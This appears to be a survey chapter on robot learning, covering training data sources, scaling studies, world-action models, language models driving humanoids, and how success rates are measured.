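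For a factory robot, the equivalent of Waymo's driverless crash record would be a record of its working hours, the number of items it handled, and how often and for how long people had to help. A success rate alone does not show whether the robot saves labour. Suppose a robot handles 100 parts an hour and succeeds with 96 of them. If a worker can fix each failure in 30 seconds, the robot needs two minutes of help an hour, and one person could look after many robots. If each failure takes five minutes to fix, it needs 20 minutes, and one person could look after three robots at most.

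## Training data: from 130,000 recorded tasks to 100,000 hours

Google's team needed 13 robots and 17 months to record the 130,000 demonstrations used to train RT-1. In July 2026 the electronics company Xiaomi presented a policy that had learned from more than 100,000 hours of recorded work (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). People did this work themselves, without robots, using handheld grippers with cameras. These are much easier to hand out than robots with trained operators.

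More training data improved the policies in the main scaling studies published in 2026. Researchers still disagree about whether more data will be enough and whether the recordings contain the information a robot needs.

### What each kind of data records

Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data because it records camera images together with the joint movements that the policy must output. The recordings also contain the sensor noise and irregularities of a real machine (*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Wu, Lu and colleagues trained the first version of Robbyant's LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation data from nine types of two-armed robot (*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, 2026).

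Each hour of data takes a robot and its operator at least an hour to record. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, and Brooks agrees with his colleague Benjie Holson that they can do little more than open and close its fingers. Many recordings are also unusable. For LingBot-VLA 2.0, Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours and kept 50,000. Software discarded jerky recordings and those in which the robot was almost still for more than 95% of the time. People then drew the robot's recorded positions over the video and removed recordings in which the two didn't match.

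Hand-held grippers let people record training data without a robot. Xiaomi used the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a gripper with a camera that a person holds like a tool. The recording shows where the gripper went, when it closed and what was in front of it. Xiaomi's recordings come from more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces, according to Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). But a person can hold the gripper at an angle that a robot's arm can't reach, and the basic device does not measure how hard it squeezes.

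At this scale, nobody can label the recordings by hand. Xiaomi's software cut them into clips of equal length, and a vision-language model described how the grippers and objects changed in each clip. A label might read "the right gripper moves the shoe from the floor to the shelf". Labelling all 100,000 hours took about two weeks. The policy learned to produce the movement that leads from the present scene to the described one, and in a later stage of training it learned to follow ordinary instructions.

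First-person video is easier still to collect, because people only have to wear a camera while they work. It shows all five fingers in use on a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't record motor commands or forces, and software has to estimate where the hands were. Special equipment helps with hand tracking. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoDex*, used Apple's Vision Pro headset to track every finger joint during 829 hours of tabletop work, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) gives 1,362 hours for EgoVerse, a later collection, and *HumanNet* (2026) scales human video to a million hours.

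A simulator records everything, including forces, but only the forces it has calculated. Kadam and Parsa count 780,000 simulated episodes in the training data of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, and 7.2 million in that of Qwen-VLA. Simulating more episodes doesn't solve the problem of contact. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, warns that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) reports that models trained on simulated data often fail when the scene, robot or task changes.

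Data from a robot's own attempts, which RECAP uses, shows what happens after the robot makes a mistake, but people have to supervise the attempts. Thousands of factory robots work around the clock, but according to Goldberg, factories save little of the data, partly because most of the robots repeat a few movements that hardly vary.

Most large models therefore combine several sources. NVIDIA's researchers describe GR00T N1's data as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real robot data at the top. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) is a collection of first-person video intended for the base. Because these large models are built on models trained on web data, which already encode knowledge of objects and words, the main question about human video is how to extract movements from it.

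### Turning human video into actions

One method uses latent actions, which are codes that a network invents for the changes it finds in video. An encoder E receives an image I_t and a slightly later one, and outputs a short code z. A decoder D then has to reconstruct the later image from the first image and the code:

z = E(I_t, I_{t+k}), and Î_{t+k} = D(I_t, z)

The code is too short to hold the whole later image, so training pushes it to hold mainly what changed, such as a hand moving to the left. A VLA can then learn to predict the code from the present image and an instruction, as if it were an action. Finally, another network learns from a small amount of robot data to translate the codes into motor commands. Kadam and Parsa list LAPA and UniVLA among the models that work this way. The method can use almost any video, but the code may also describe changes unrelated to the hands, such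 as the whole image shifting when the wearer's head turns.

The other method estimates the hand movements explicitly and writes them in coordinates that a robot can share. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, did this at NVIDIA with 20,854 hours of first-person video, mostly from ordinary workplaces and homes. For each moment t, software estimates the position and orientation of the camera in the room, C_t, and of the wrist relative to the camera, H_t. Combining them gives the wrist's place in the room, and a comparison with the start of the action chunk gives the movement:

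W_t = C_t H_t, and ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ W_t

Suppose the wrist starts 40 centimetres in front of the camera. The wearer leans forward 10 centimetres, and the wrist ends up 35 centimetres in front of the camera. The hand has come closer in the image, but it has moved forward 10 + 35 − 40 = 5 centimetres in the room. The robot's hand should also move forward 5 centimetres.

For the fingers, the software finds 21 points on the human hand and searches for the joint angles that bring a robot hand closest to the same posture without exceeding the robot hand's joint limits. Zheng and colleagues used a 22-joint robot hand made by Sharpa. People have no joint sensors, so for human recordings the model receives a learned placeholder instead of joint readings.

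When the team dropped the finger positions and kept only the wrist movements, the policy did poorly on every task, often holding tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Fingertip positions worked better on some tasks, but small errors in them could produce impossible joint angles. Full joint angles gave the most consistent results.

LingBot-VLA 2.0 also learned from human video, using the 55-number format that its robots share. Wu and colleagues stored hand paths in room coordinates, then expressed them relative to the camera's position at the moment of the action. They started with about 20,000 hours of video and kept half. The rejected clips included those in which another person's hands were prominent and those in which software found a valid hand position in less than 20% of the frames.

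### What more data buys

Scaling studies can measure a policy's prediction error or its success on a real robot. Prediction error is an open-loop test of how far the policy's predicted movements are from recorded movements it wasn't trained on. Success on a real robot is a closed-loop test, and it is what users care about. The table summarises three studies that varied only the amount of pretraining data.

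| Model | Data | Range | Prediction error | Real robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-VLA (Wu and colleagues) | Teleoperation | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Not reported | Success and partial progress rose on 25 tasks |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*) | Hand-held grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | Fell | Success rose from 53% to 75% on 4 tasks |
| EgoScale (Zheng and colleagues) | First-person video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Fell from about 0.024 to 0.015 | Average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on 5 tasks |

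LingBot-VLA's improvement showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar on three types of robot. But its better version completed only 16.9% of attempts and 35.2% of the steps on the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four types of robot, after 130 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 completed 13.0% of attempts. The tests were deliberately varied, and about half of their basic movements were not among the 100 most common ones in the training data. A model with a success rate of 17% has plenty of room to improve, so the lack of a plateau is weak evidence of how reliable it could become.

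Xiaomi trained versions of a model with 5 billion weights on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings, then gave every version the same further training, mostly on robot data. The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa in rooms they had never been in. Without any gripper data, they succeeded in 26% of attempts. Success rose to 53% with the first 2,500 hours, 69% with half the data and 75% with all of it. The first 2,500 hours therefore added more (27 percentage points) than the remaining 17,500 (22 points).

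This is still a useful rate of improvement, but Xiaomi stopped the comparison at 20,000 hours, short of 100,000, because of its computing budget. If every further doubling added another six points, 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 89%, but gains usually shrink as success approaches 100%. Larger models also helped. With 20,000 hours of data, versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion weights succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts.

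Xiaomi trained the released model on the gripper recordings, then on about 10,000 hours of more closely matched data, including over 7,200 hours that its own robots recorded in real homes. The model then learned four new tasks, such as refilling a printer, from an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5. With four times as many demonstrations, the success rates were 85% and 53%, according to Xiaomi Robotics. The two models differ in both design and data, so the comparison can't show how much the extra hours contributed. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi published the model in August, with code for its later training and for using it on robots. Other laboratories can test the model, but they would need the gripper recordings to extend the curve.

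Zheng and colleagues found the neatest relationship between data and prediction error. For 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, the error L fitted the line

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

almost perfectly. Here D is the amount of video in thousands of hours. (The paper gives it in hours, but then the error would be negative from about 3,000 hours onward.) Each doubling lowers the error by about 0.002. The line can't continue forever, because it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, long before which mistakes in the estimated hand positions should set a limit.

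The robot's average score also rose with the amount of training video, from 0.30 to 0.71. The score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. In the test with tongs, for instance, a robot earned 0.4 for picking up the tongs and another 0.2 for lifting the fruit with them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prediction error is a good guide to performance on the robot. Their evidence supports this for models that differ only in how much video they trained on. The evidence is weaker for comparing models of different designs, since Hawke and colleagues found that a version of Wayve's early network with a lower error could drive worse than one with a higher error.

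Another reason for caution is that the NVIDIA team calculated the error by averaging 16 predicted movements and comparing the result with the recording. The average of several good movements can be a bad one. Falling prediction error is an early and easily measured sign that training is working, but tests on robots have to confirm it.

NVIDIA later added the EgoScale recordings to the training data of GR00T N1.7, an open model in the same series as GR00T N1, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The survey's list of unknowns includes how far the trend continues and how well the method works for hands very unlike human ones. The start-up Generalist AI also pursues scale. It announced GEN-0 (2025) and GEN-1 (2026) in blog posts, the first of which presents GEN-0 as a model that scales with physical interaction. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* cites both among models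 that use data from portable devices.

### Which data builds which ability

π0.5's developers had found that data from other robots helped with household tasks in general, while web data helped mainly with unfamiliar kinds of object. The newer studies add evidence on grippers and human video.

In Xiaomi's tests, the version trained without gripper recordings never put the shoes away, although it started from a web-trained model and used the same robot data as the others. The version with 20,000 hours of recordings succeeded in 75% of attempts. Tasks that involved a lot of contact improved most. Web training can teach a model what a shoe is, but that does not help much with getting it onto a rack, and the robot data alone had apparently not taught the movement.

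Besides the 20,854 hours of human video, Zheng and colleagues recorded 344 tabletop tasks in which people and robots worked in matching scenes with matching cameras. The people wore gloves that tracked their fingers. These recordings took about 50 hours of human work and four hours of robot work. Training on both collections worked best, and on most tasks a model trained on the large, noisy video collection did better than one trained only on the small, precise one.

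The two kinds of earlier training depended on each other even more when the robot had to learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations for each object. With both, it folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed bottles in 55%. It failed when either was missing. A reasonable interpretation is that the robot learns a wide range of hand movements from the large collection, and learns from the small one how those movements correspond to its own motors and cameras. Human video also raised the success rate of a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks tested.

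These results suggest that human video can't completely replace robot data. For the five main tasks, each robot still received 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for rolling a shirt. *HumanScale* (2026) goes further, arguing that human video can outperform real-robot data in pretraining, but that claim also concerns the first stage of training.

Hours are also a crude measure of training data, because variety matters too, as it did for RT-1 and π0.7. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which new environments and objects kept improving performance, while more demonstrations with the same environments and objects soon stopped helping.

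### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how soon. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, roughly the size of π0's 10,000 hours, and a group of robots had recorded it in a little under a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to collect as much.

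He takes the first figure from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not show the conversion. For text, it is easy to check. A person who reads 240 words a minute and never sleeps gets through

240 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 126 million words a year,

so 100,000 years corresponds to about 12.6 trillion words. That is a realistic size for the training text of a modern language model.

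Data collection has already sped up. By the same round-the-clock count, Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are 11.4 years, which reduces the ratio from 100,000 to about 8,800. HumanNet's million hours of video would bring it below 900, though without motor commands. Goldberg's forecast held the collection rate constant, so it was bound to become outdated, but he offered it more to illustrate the problem than to predict a date. A ratio of 8,800 is still large, and closing the gap would take 13 more doublings of the data.

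Nobody knows whether robots need to close the data gap with language models. They may need less data because they start from models that have already learned about objects and language from the web. π0.5 could tidy unfamiliar homes with only 400 hours of mobile robot data alongside its other sources. But in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said he expects robots to need more data than language models because he considers their task more complex. The ratio of hours can't settle the question, because there is no common measure of how useful an hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry are for training.

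His solution is to get robots into paid work first. Engineers would combine learned parts with conventional modules, such as a path planner, to make the robots as reliable as customers expect. The robots would then collect data as they work, which would improve them and prepare them for related jobs.

Goldberg gives two examples, Waymo's taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. In four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. That is about 193,000 hours, nearly twice Xiaomi's total. Paid work thus produced more data than a large collection campaign, but nearly all of it shows packages. Goldberg expects such robots to gradually learn related skills, as Ambi's did when they moved from sorting packages to stacking them. It is unclear how many such steps it would take to reach a task like clearing a kitchen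 table.

Those who think scale will be enough cite a history that Goldberg also accepts. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human expertise. The new studies add curves from robots, all still rising at 20,000 hours of data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* identifies the volume of data as the main bottleneck, because enlarging the model reduced prediction error less than adding data did. Zheng and colleagues treat people as one more kind of body a robot can learn from, which would make billions of potential sources of training data available.

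EgoScale also counts against a claim by Goldberg, who wrote that noise and imprecision make video unreliable for robot learning, and that recovering exact finger movements from it would remain an unsolved problem for the foreseeable future. The finger positions in EgoScale were noisy, but they still helped. His warning may still hold for the 35,000 years of video he estimates are on YouTube, since most of it does not come from a head-mounted camera. No one has yet shown that scale alone can make a general-purpose robot as reliable as a commercial package-sorting machine.

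### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks's objection would apply even if the data were unlimited. In his 2025 essay, he argues that recordings of hands leave out touch, the sense that dexterity depends on most. He says end-to-end learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had long known how to capture and store them in a form that preserves what matters to a listener, viewer or reader. No comparable technology can record what a hand feels while it ties a knot and play it back later.

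Brooks supports this with research on human touch. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she failed several times to pick up a match, fumbled with the one she finally grasped, and took four times as long. According to a review that Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add information about force.

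Brooks mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoid robots. Figure announced in 2025 that its robots would learn "directly from everyday human video". Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked up objects. Brooks said it was probably dumb to believe that such recordings could teach robots dexterity, and predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

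The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but weaker evidence that dexterity is impossible without touch, since the woman did light the match. The test also doesn't show how well a hand could learn to manage with vision alone, because she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. Robots can also have cameras in places where people have no eyes. In EgoScale, cameras on the inside of each wrist faced the palm and filmed the fingers at close range.

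That robot's tasks are the most relevant new evidence. It separated one card from a tightly stacked deck, unscrewed bottle caps, and used a syringe to move liquid from one tube to another. Zheng and colleagues list only three cameras as its perception system. The results contradict the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that recordings without touch can't contribute to dexterity at all. They don't refute the weaker version, because the robot learned each task with the help of teleoperated demonstrations, often earned only part of the available points, and worked at a laboratory table. None of the tasks required it to find something by feel where cameras can't see, such as a coin in a pocket.

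Engineers are also trying to add touch to the data. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand mounted alongside it. Sensors in the robot hand's fingers and palm record touch, and the person feels the forces on the robot hand's joints. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two-handed robots on first-person demonstrations that include touch. Wu and colleagues cite several models that combine force or touch readings with camera images.

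Touch datasets are still small. FuSe, a public collection that records touch along with other senses, contains 27,000 episodes from a single type of robot arm, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). A direct test of Brooks's argument would train the same policy on the same demonstrations with and without the touch signals, then repeat the comparison with more data. Cameras would be enough for those tasks if the performance gap between the two versions closed as the data grew, but if the gap remained, more video would not replace touch sensing.

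## Controlling robots by predicting video, and with general language models

A VLA's backbone has learned mostly from still images and text, so it has to learn how things move from robot recordings, which are scarce. Two newer approaches avoid this problem. One builds the policy from a video generator, which has already learned from web video how scenes change. The other lets a general language model, of the kind that writes software, control a robot through code or ready-made skills.

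### From video plans to world-action models

UniPi (2023) treated robot control as video generation. Given an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", it generated a video of the task. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, then computed the robot's actions from the frames, as Kadam and Parsa describe. For example, if the gripper is five centimetres higher in the next frame, the arm has to move up five centimetres. The video generator can learn from any video, and only the second network needs recordings of robot actions. However, the generated video may show a movement that the robot can't make, and the second network may compute the wrong actions from it.

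Later models learned to predict the video and the actions together. The two kinds of policy learn different probabilities:

- VLA: π(A | o)
- World-action model: p(O, A | o, ℓ)

Here A is an action chunk, o is the current observation (which includes the instruction in the first formula), ℓ is the instruction and O is the future camera images. A VLA learns mainly from the recorded actions. A world-action model also has to predict how the whole scene will change, so it gets much more information from each recording, and it can learn from videos without recorded actions.

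### DreamZero

NVIDIA's DreamZero is a world-action model with 14 billion weights. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started from a model that turns an image into a video and added small parts for joint readings and actions. They describe its job as a product of UniPi's two steps:

p(O, A | o, ℓ) = p(O | o, ℓ) × p(A | o, O)

The first factor predicts the video, and the second infers the actions from it. The instruction appears only in the first, much as π0.5's instruction affected its movements only through the subtask. Unlike UniPi, DreamZero uses one network for both steps. It learns them together by flow matching, so training to reduce errors in the actions also adjusts the part that predicts video.

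The team recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation on the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and offices. Operators did varied, useful work rather than repeating set tasks. The average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks.

DreamZero predicts 48 actions at a time, enough for 1.6 seconds, along with the matching video. A video generator that continues from its own frames tends to drift, because each small error becomes part of the input for the next frames. DreamZero keeps these errors from building up by replacing the predicted frames in its memory with real camera frames after each chunk of actions. If it predicted that the gripper would lift a cup but the cup slipped, the next prediction starts from the slipped cup. The robot can still get into situations unlike its training data.

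The first version was far too slow, taking about 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut the computing time to about 0.15 seconds, which allows roughly seven predictions a second. Much of the gain came from generating each chunk in one step instead of 16. The rest came from newer hardware, lower-precision arithmetic and splitting some of the work between two processors. The robot carries out 30 actions a second and keeps moving while the model computes.

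The team compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. Both had trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots before training on the same data as DreamZero. The table shows the better VLA result in each row. "Progress" includes credit for partly finished tasks.

| Test in Ye and colleagues | DreamZero | Better VLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
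| AgiBot, unseen tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, unseen tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, unseen tasks, full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The AgiBot's unseen tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction, which earned them partial credit. VLAs that started without any robot training made less than 1% progress.

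The advantage in progress on the AgiBot is large, but the advantage in full success on the Franka arm is less certain because each model made only 40 attempts. The rates of 22.5% and 12.5% represent nine and five successes. Model size may also explain part of the difference. Ye and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps, but each step involves more computation in a larger model, and π0.5's predecessor, π0, had only about 3.3 billion weights.

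DreamZero's lead also shrank when the models were trained further on a particular task. After training on 33 hours of shirt folding or 40 hours of table clearing, it performed about as well as the pretrained VLAs, and it was clearly better only at packing fruit. Its strength is in tasks that nobody has collected demonstrations for. Adding 12 minutes of human video, or 20 minutes of video from another robot, raised its progress on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms.

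Most of DreamZero's failures began when the model predicted a wrong video, which the robot then followed accurately. Engineers can watch the video to see what the model predicted, which makes it a little easier to interpret than end-to-end policies usually are.

### Planning with predicted outcomes

A robot can also use a model that predicts outcomes to compare several actions before it moves. Kadam and Parsa describe Cosmos Policy, a video generator fine-tuned to output actions, the state that would follow, and an estimate of how good that state is. The robot can then predict the outcome of each of several candidate action chunks and carry out the one with the highest estimated value.

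If a cup stands near the edge of a table, for instance, the model might predict that a fast grasp will knock it off and a slow one will lift it. The robot can then reject the fast grasp without trying it. But wrong predictions can lead to bad choices, and each extra candidate action takes more computing time. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. These scores alone don't show how much planning contributed.

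### Does the robot need to imagine the future?

A video contains far more data than an action chunk, so most of a world-action model's computing time goes into frames that the robot never uses directly. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested whether a model could learn from video and then skip the prediction when controlling a robot. Training minimised the errors in both actions and video,

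L = L_action + λL_video,

but in use the model processed only the current images and generated only actions. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, it succeeded in 91.8% of attempts. Two otherwise similar versions that generated the future as well scored 90.6% and 91.3%. Without L_video in training, the score fell to 83.8%, and a real robot managed to fold a towel in only 10% of attempts. Skipping the video also cut the delay from 810 milliseconds in the slowest version to 190. Yuan and colleagues concluded that predicting video helps mainly during training.

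In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that this conclusion depends on how similar the tests are to the training data. They used Fast-WAM's design and changed only whether the part that generates actions could use the model's internal signals about the future. The table shows success rates on LIBERO's simulated tasks.

| Test in Zhou and colleagues | With the future | Without it |
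| --- | --- | --- |
| Same conditions as in training | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, with videos but no actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Under familiar conditions the difference is less than one percentage point, which agrees with Yuan's result. It is much larger under the new conditions, especially in the last row. Videos of the new tasks barely helped the model unless it could predict the future while controlling the robot.

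However, it did not need a clear picture of the future. Zhou and colleagues ran the video part once, on frames of pure noise, and recovered almost all of the benefit. Running nine more steps to turn the noise into a finished video added at most 1.8 points. This is probably because the network must roughly predict the future before it can begin to remove the noise, and the action part can use that prediction from the internal signals. DreamZero's final speed-up fits this explanation, since it also generates actions while the predicted video is still very noisy, with little loss in performance.

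The model that Zhou and colleagues built on this finding is 3.8 times as fast as one that generates the whole video, and takes at most 1.2 times as long as one that does not predict the future. It scored 79.5% under the changed conditions, higher than either. Delay is therefore a smaller objection to world-action models than it was at the start of 2026, although they still need a large video network.

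Video-based policies' weaker language understanding may be harder to fix. Kadam and Parsa note that a video generator has learned how scenes change but not how to reason about instructions. In DreamZero's results, however, the VLAs failed to follow instructions. One possible explanation is that a VLA can understand an instruction about shoelaces without having learned the movements to carry it out. Developers now combine the two approaches. UniWAM adds a reasoning module to a video-based policy, while π0.7, a VLA, uses generated goal images.

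VLAs with enough robot training also remain competitive. In Yuan's towel-folding test, a pretrained π0.5 succeeded most often and was the fastest. The video-trained models clearly beat only the version of π0.5 that had no earlier robot training.

Humanoids add a difficulty because the body may not move exactly as the policy specifies. In *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a world-action model outputs target movements, and a separate controller follows them while keeping the robot balanced. If the controller shifts the trunk to prevent a fall, the hand ends up away from its target. The model therefore learns to predict both the action and the position the body will actually reach. It picked up candy in 70.6% of attempts, compared with 43.3% for Fast-WAM.

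### Generated video as training data

A video generator can also help train an ordinary policy. DreamGen generates videos of a robot doing tasks that nobody has recorded, and software estimates the missing actions. A policy then trains on the videos and estimated actions as if they were demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa report that a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours this way, although its teleoperation data covered only one task. The training data for GR00T N1 included about 300,000 of these generated recordings.

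This moves the computationally heavy work of generating video from the robot to the data centre, where a delay of several seconds doesn't matter. But the video can't supply information the generator hasn't learned. It may show a hand lifting a heavy pot without effort, and like recorded video it contains no force data.

### Language models that choose a robot's skills

The second alternative to a VLA began with language models as planners. Google's SayCan (2022) had a library of skills, such as finding or picking up a particular object. For every skill k, a language model estimated how useful it would be as the next step towards the instruction ℓ. A learned value function estimated the chance that it would succeed in the robot's present state s. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

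p(k is useful | ℓ) × p(k succeeds | s)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the estimated chance of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The system needed the second estimate because the language model received no images of the room.

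PaLM-E (2023) removed that limitation by feeding images and other sensor readings into a language model with 562 billion weights. It was still a planner and left the movements to other policies. RT-2 then adapted a version of PaLM-E to output the movements directly. For about three years afterwards, VLAs were the more prominent line of work.

Researchers have returned to using general models as planners now that the models are much stronger. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a real Unitree G1 humanoid without a VLA in between. The model chooses among skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and is told whether each one worked. It also has a memory of where the robot has seen things. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view when it started.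 These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the system fails.

### A humanoid controlled by a coding agent

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated G1 humanoid, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked as a coding agent that could write and run programs, then revise them based on the results. It first made five practice attempts at each task, keeping only its files, which included notes, code and skills it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a different room and starting from a fresh copy of those files.

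OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at four of the ten tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking to a goal. The other models also walked to their goal every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the remaining six tasks. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

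The models did best on tasks where the hard part was working out the answer or where the movement was simple and repeatable. They did less well with cloth and dishes, which require the hand to keep adjusting as it touches them. This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox, although the conveyor task shows that the models can already do some precise handling.

This is very different from end-to-end control of the motors. Practice changed only the language model's files, not its weights, and the model controlled the robot's joints through its code rather than directly. A walking humanoid has to correct its balance many times a second, much faster than a large language model can process an image and reply, so a quicker program has to handle balance.

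Anthropic found that language models' success at controlling robots depended heavily on the interface. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. But using predefined movements does not always work better. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test when it guided the movements from camera images, but in only 25% of attempts at a simpler test when it had to pick predefined movements from text descriptions. A description such as "move to the object" may leave out information the model needs.

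### Real robots and a blurred line

Tests on real robots also show rapid progress, which matters because success in simulation may not carry over to real machines. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, gives models control of two-armed robots for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

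Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks into one index. By late November, general language models held the top two places, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the leading policy succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 25% of tasks in August 2026, and on 43% by November. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

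The language models are also slow and expensive. Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for delays, and each attempt cost about $5. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* adds that language models may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. The general model could plausibly decide what to do while a smaller policy handles fast movements, much as Waymo uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes and other networks for quick reactions. The general model could also write a program once for the robot to reuse, which would spread the cost over many attempts.

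These results make it harder to separate digital models from embodied ones. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra largely as a model for working on computers. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that within weeks an OpenAI employee had connected it to a cheap robot arm, and it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth try. Such a model can operate a robot through code, as it can other devices. The complete system of model, code, controller and robot is embodied AI, but the same model is purely digital when it edits a spreadsheet.

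Models trained largely on digital material can now do some physical work, which somewhat further weakens the older argument that intelligence needs a body. Models trained specifically for robots are still faster, and the laundry and dishwasher results show that general models still lack much of the necessary handling skill. But the jump on XDOF's test came from a new version of a general model, so a robot's abilities can now change considerably when its owner switches to the latest release.

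## How well learned robots hold up under testing

GPT-6.2 Astra had a 41% success rate on XDOF's two-armed robots, and π0.5 had an 83% success rate at putting objects away. These figures are little help in judging which policy is better, because the robots, tasks and rules were different.

### What a success rate measures

In a typical test, someone arranges a scene and gives the robot an instruction, and an observer or a program records whether the robot finished in time. The success rate is the share of attempts that worked. It depends on the policy and on how far the tester moves the objects between attempts, how closely the lighting and cameras match the training data, and how the tester words the instruction.

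Testers therefore have a lot of control over the success rate. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute's LBM team made its tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates of about 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The team warns that more varied starting positions or fewer demonstrations would lower its absolute rates, and considers the comparisons between policies more important. The time limit can also matter. The team's robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulator ended each attempt at a fixed time while human operators let the robot continue. When the team applied the same time limit to the real attempts, the success rate was similarly low.

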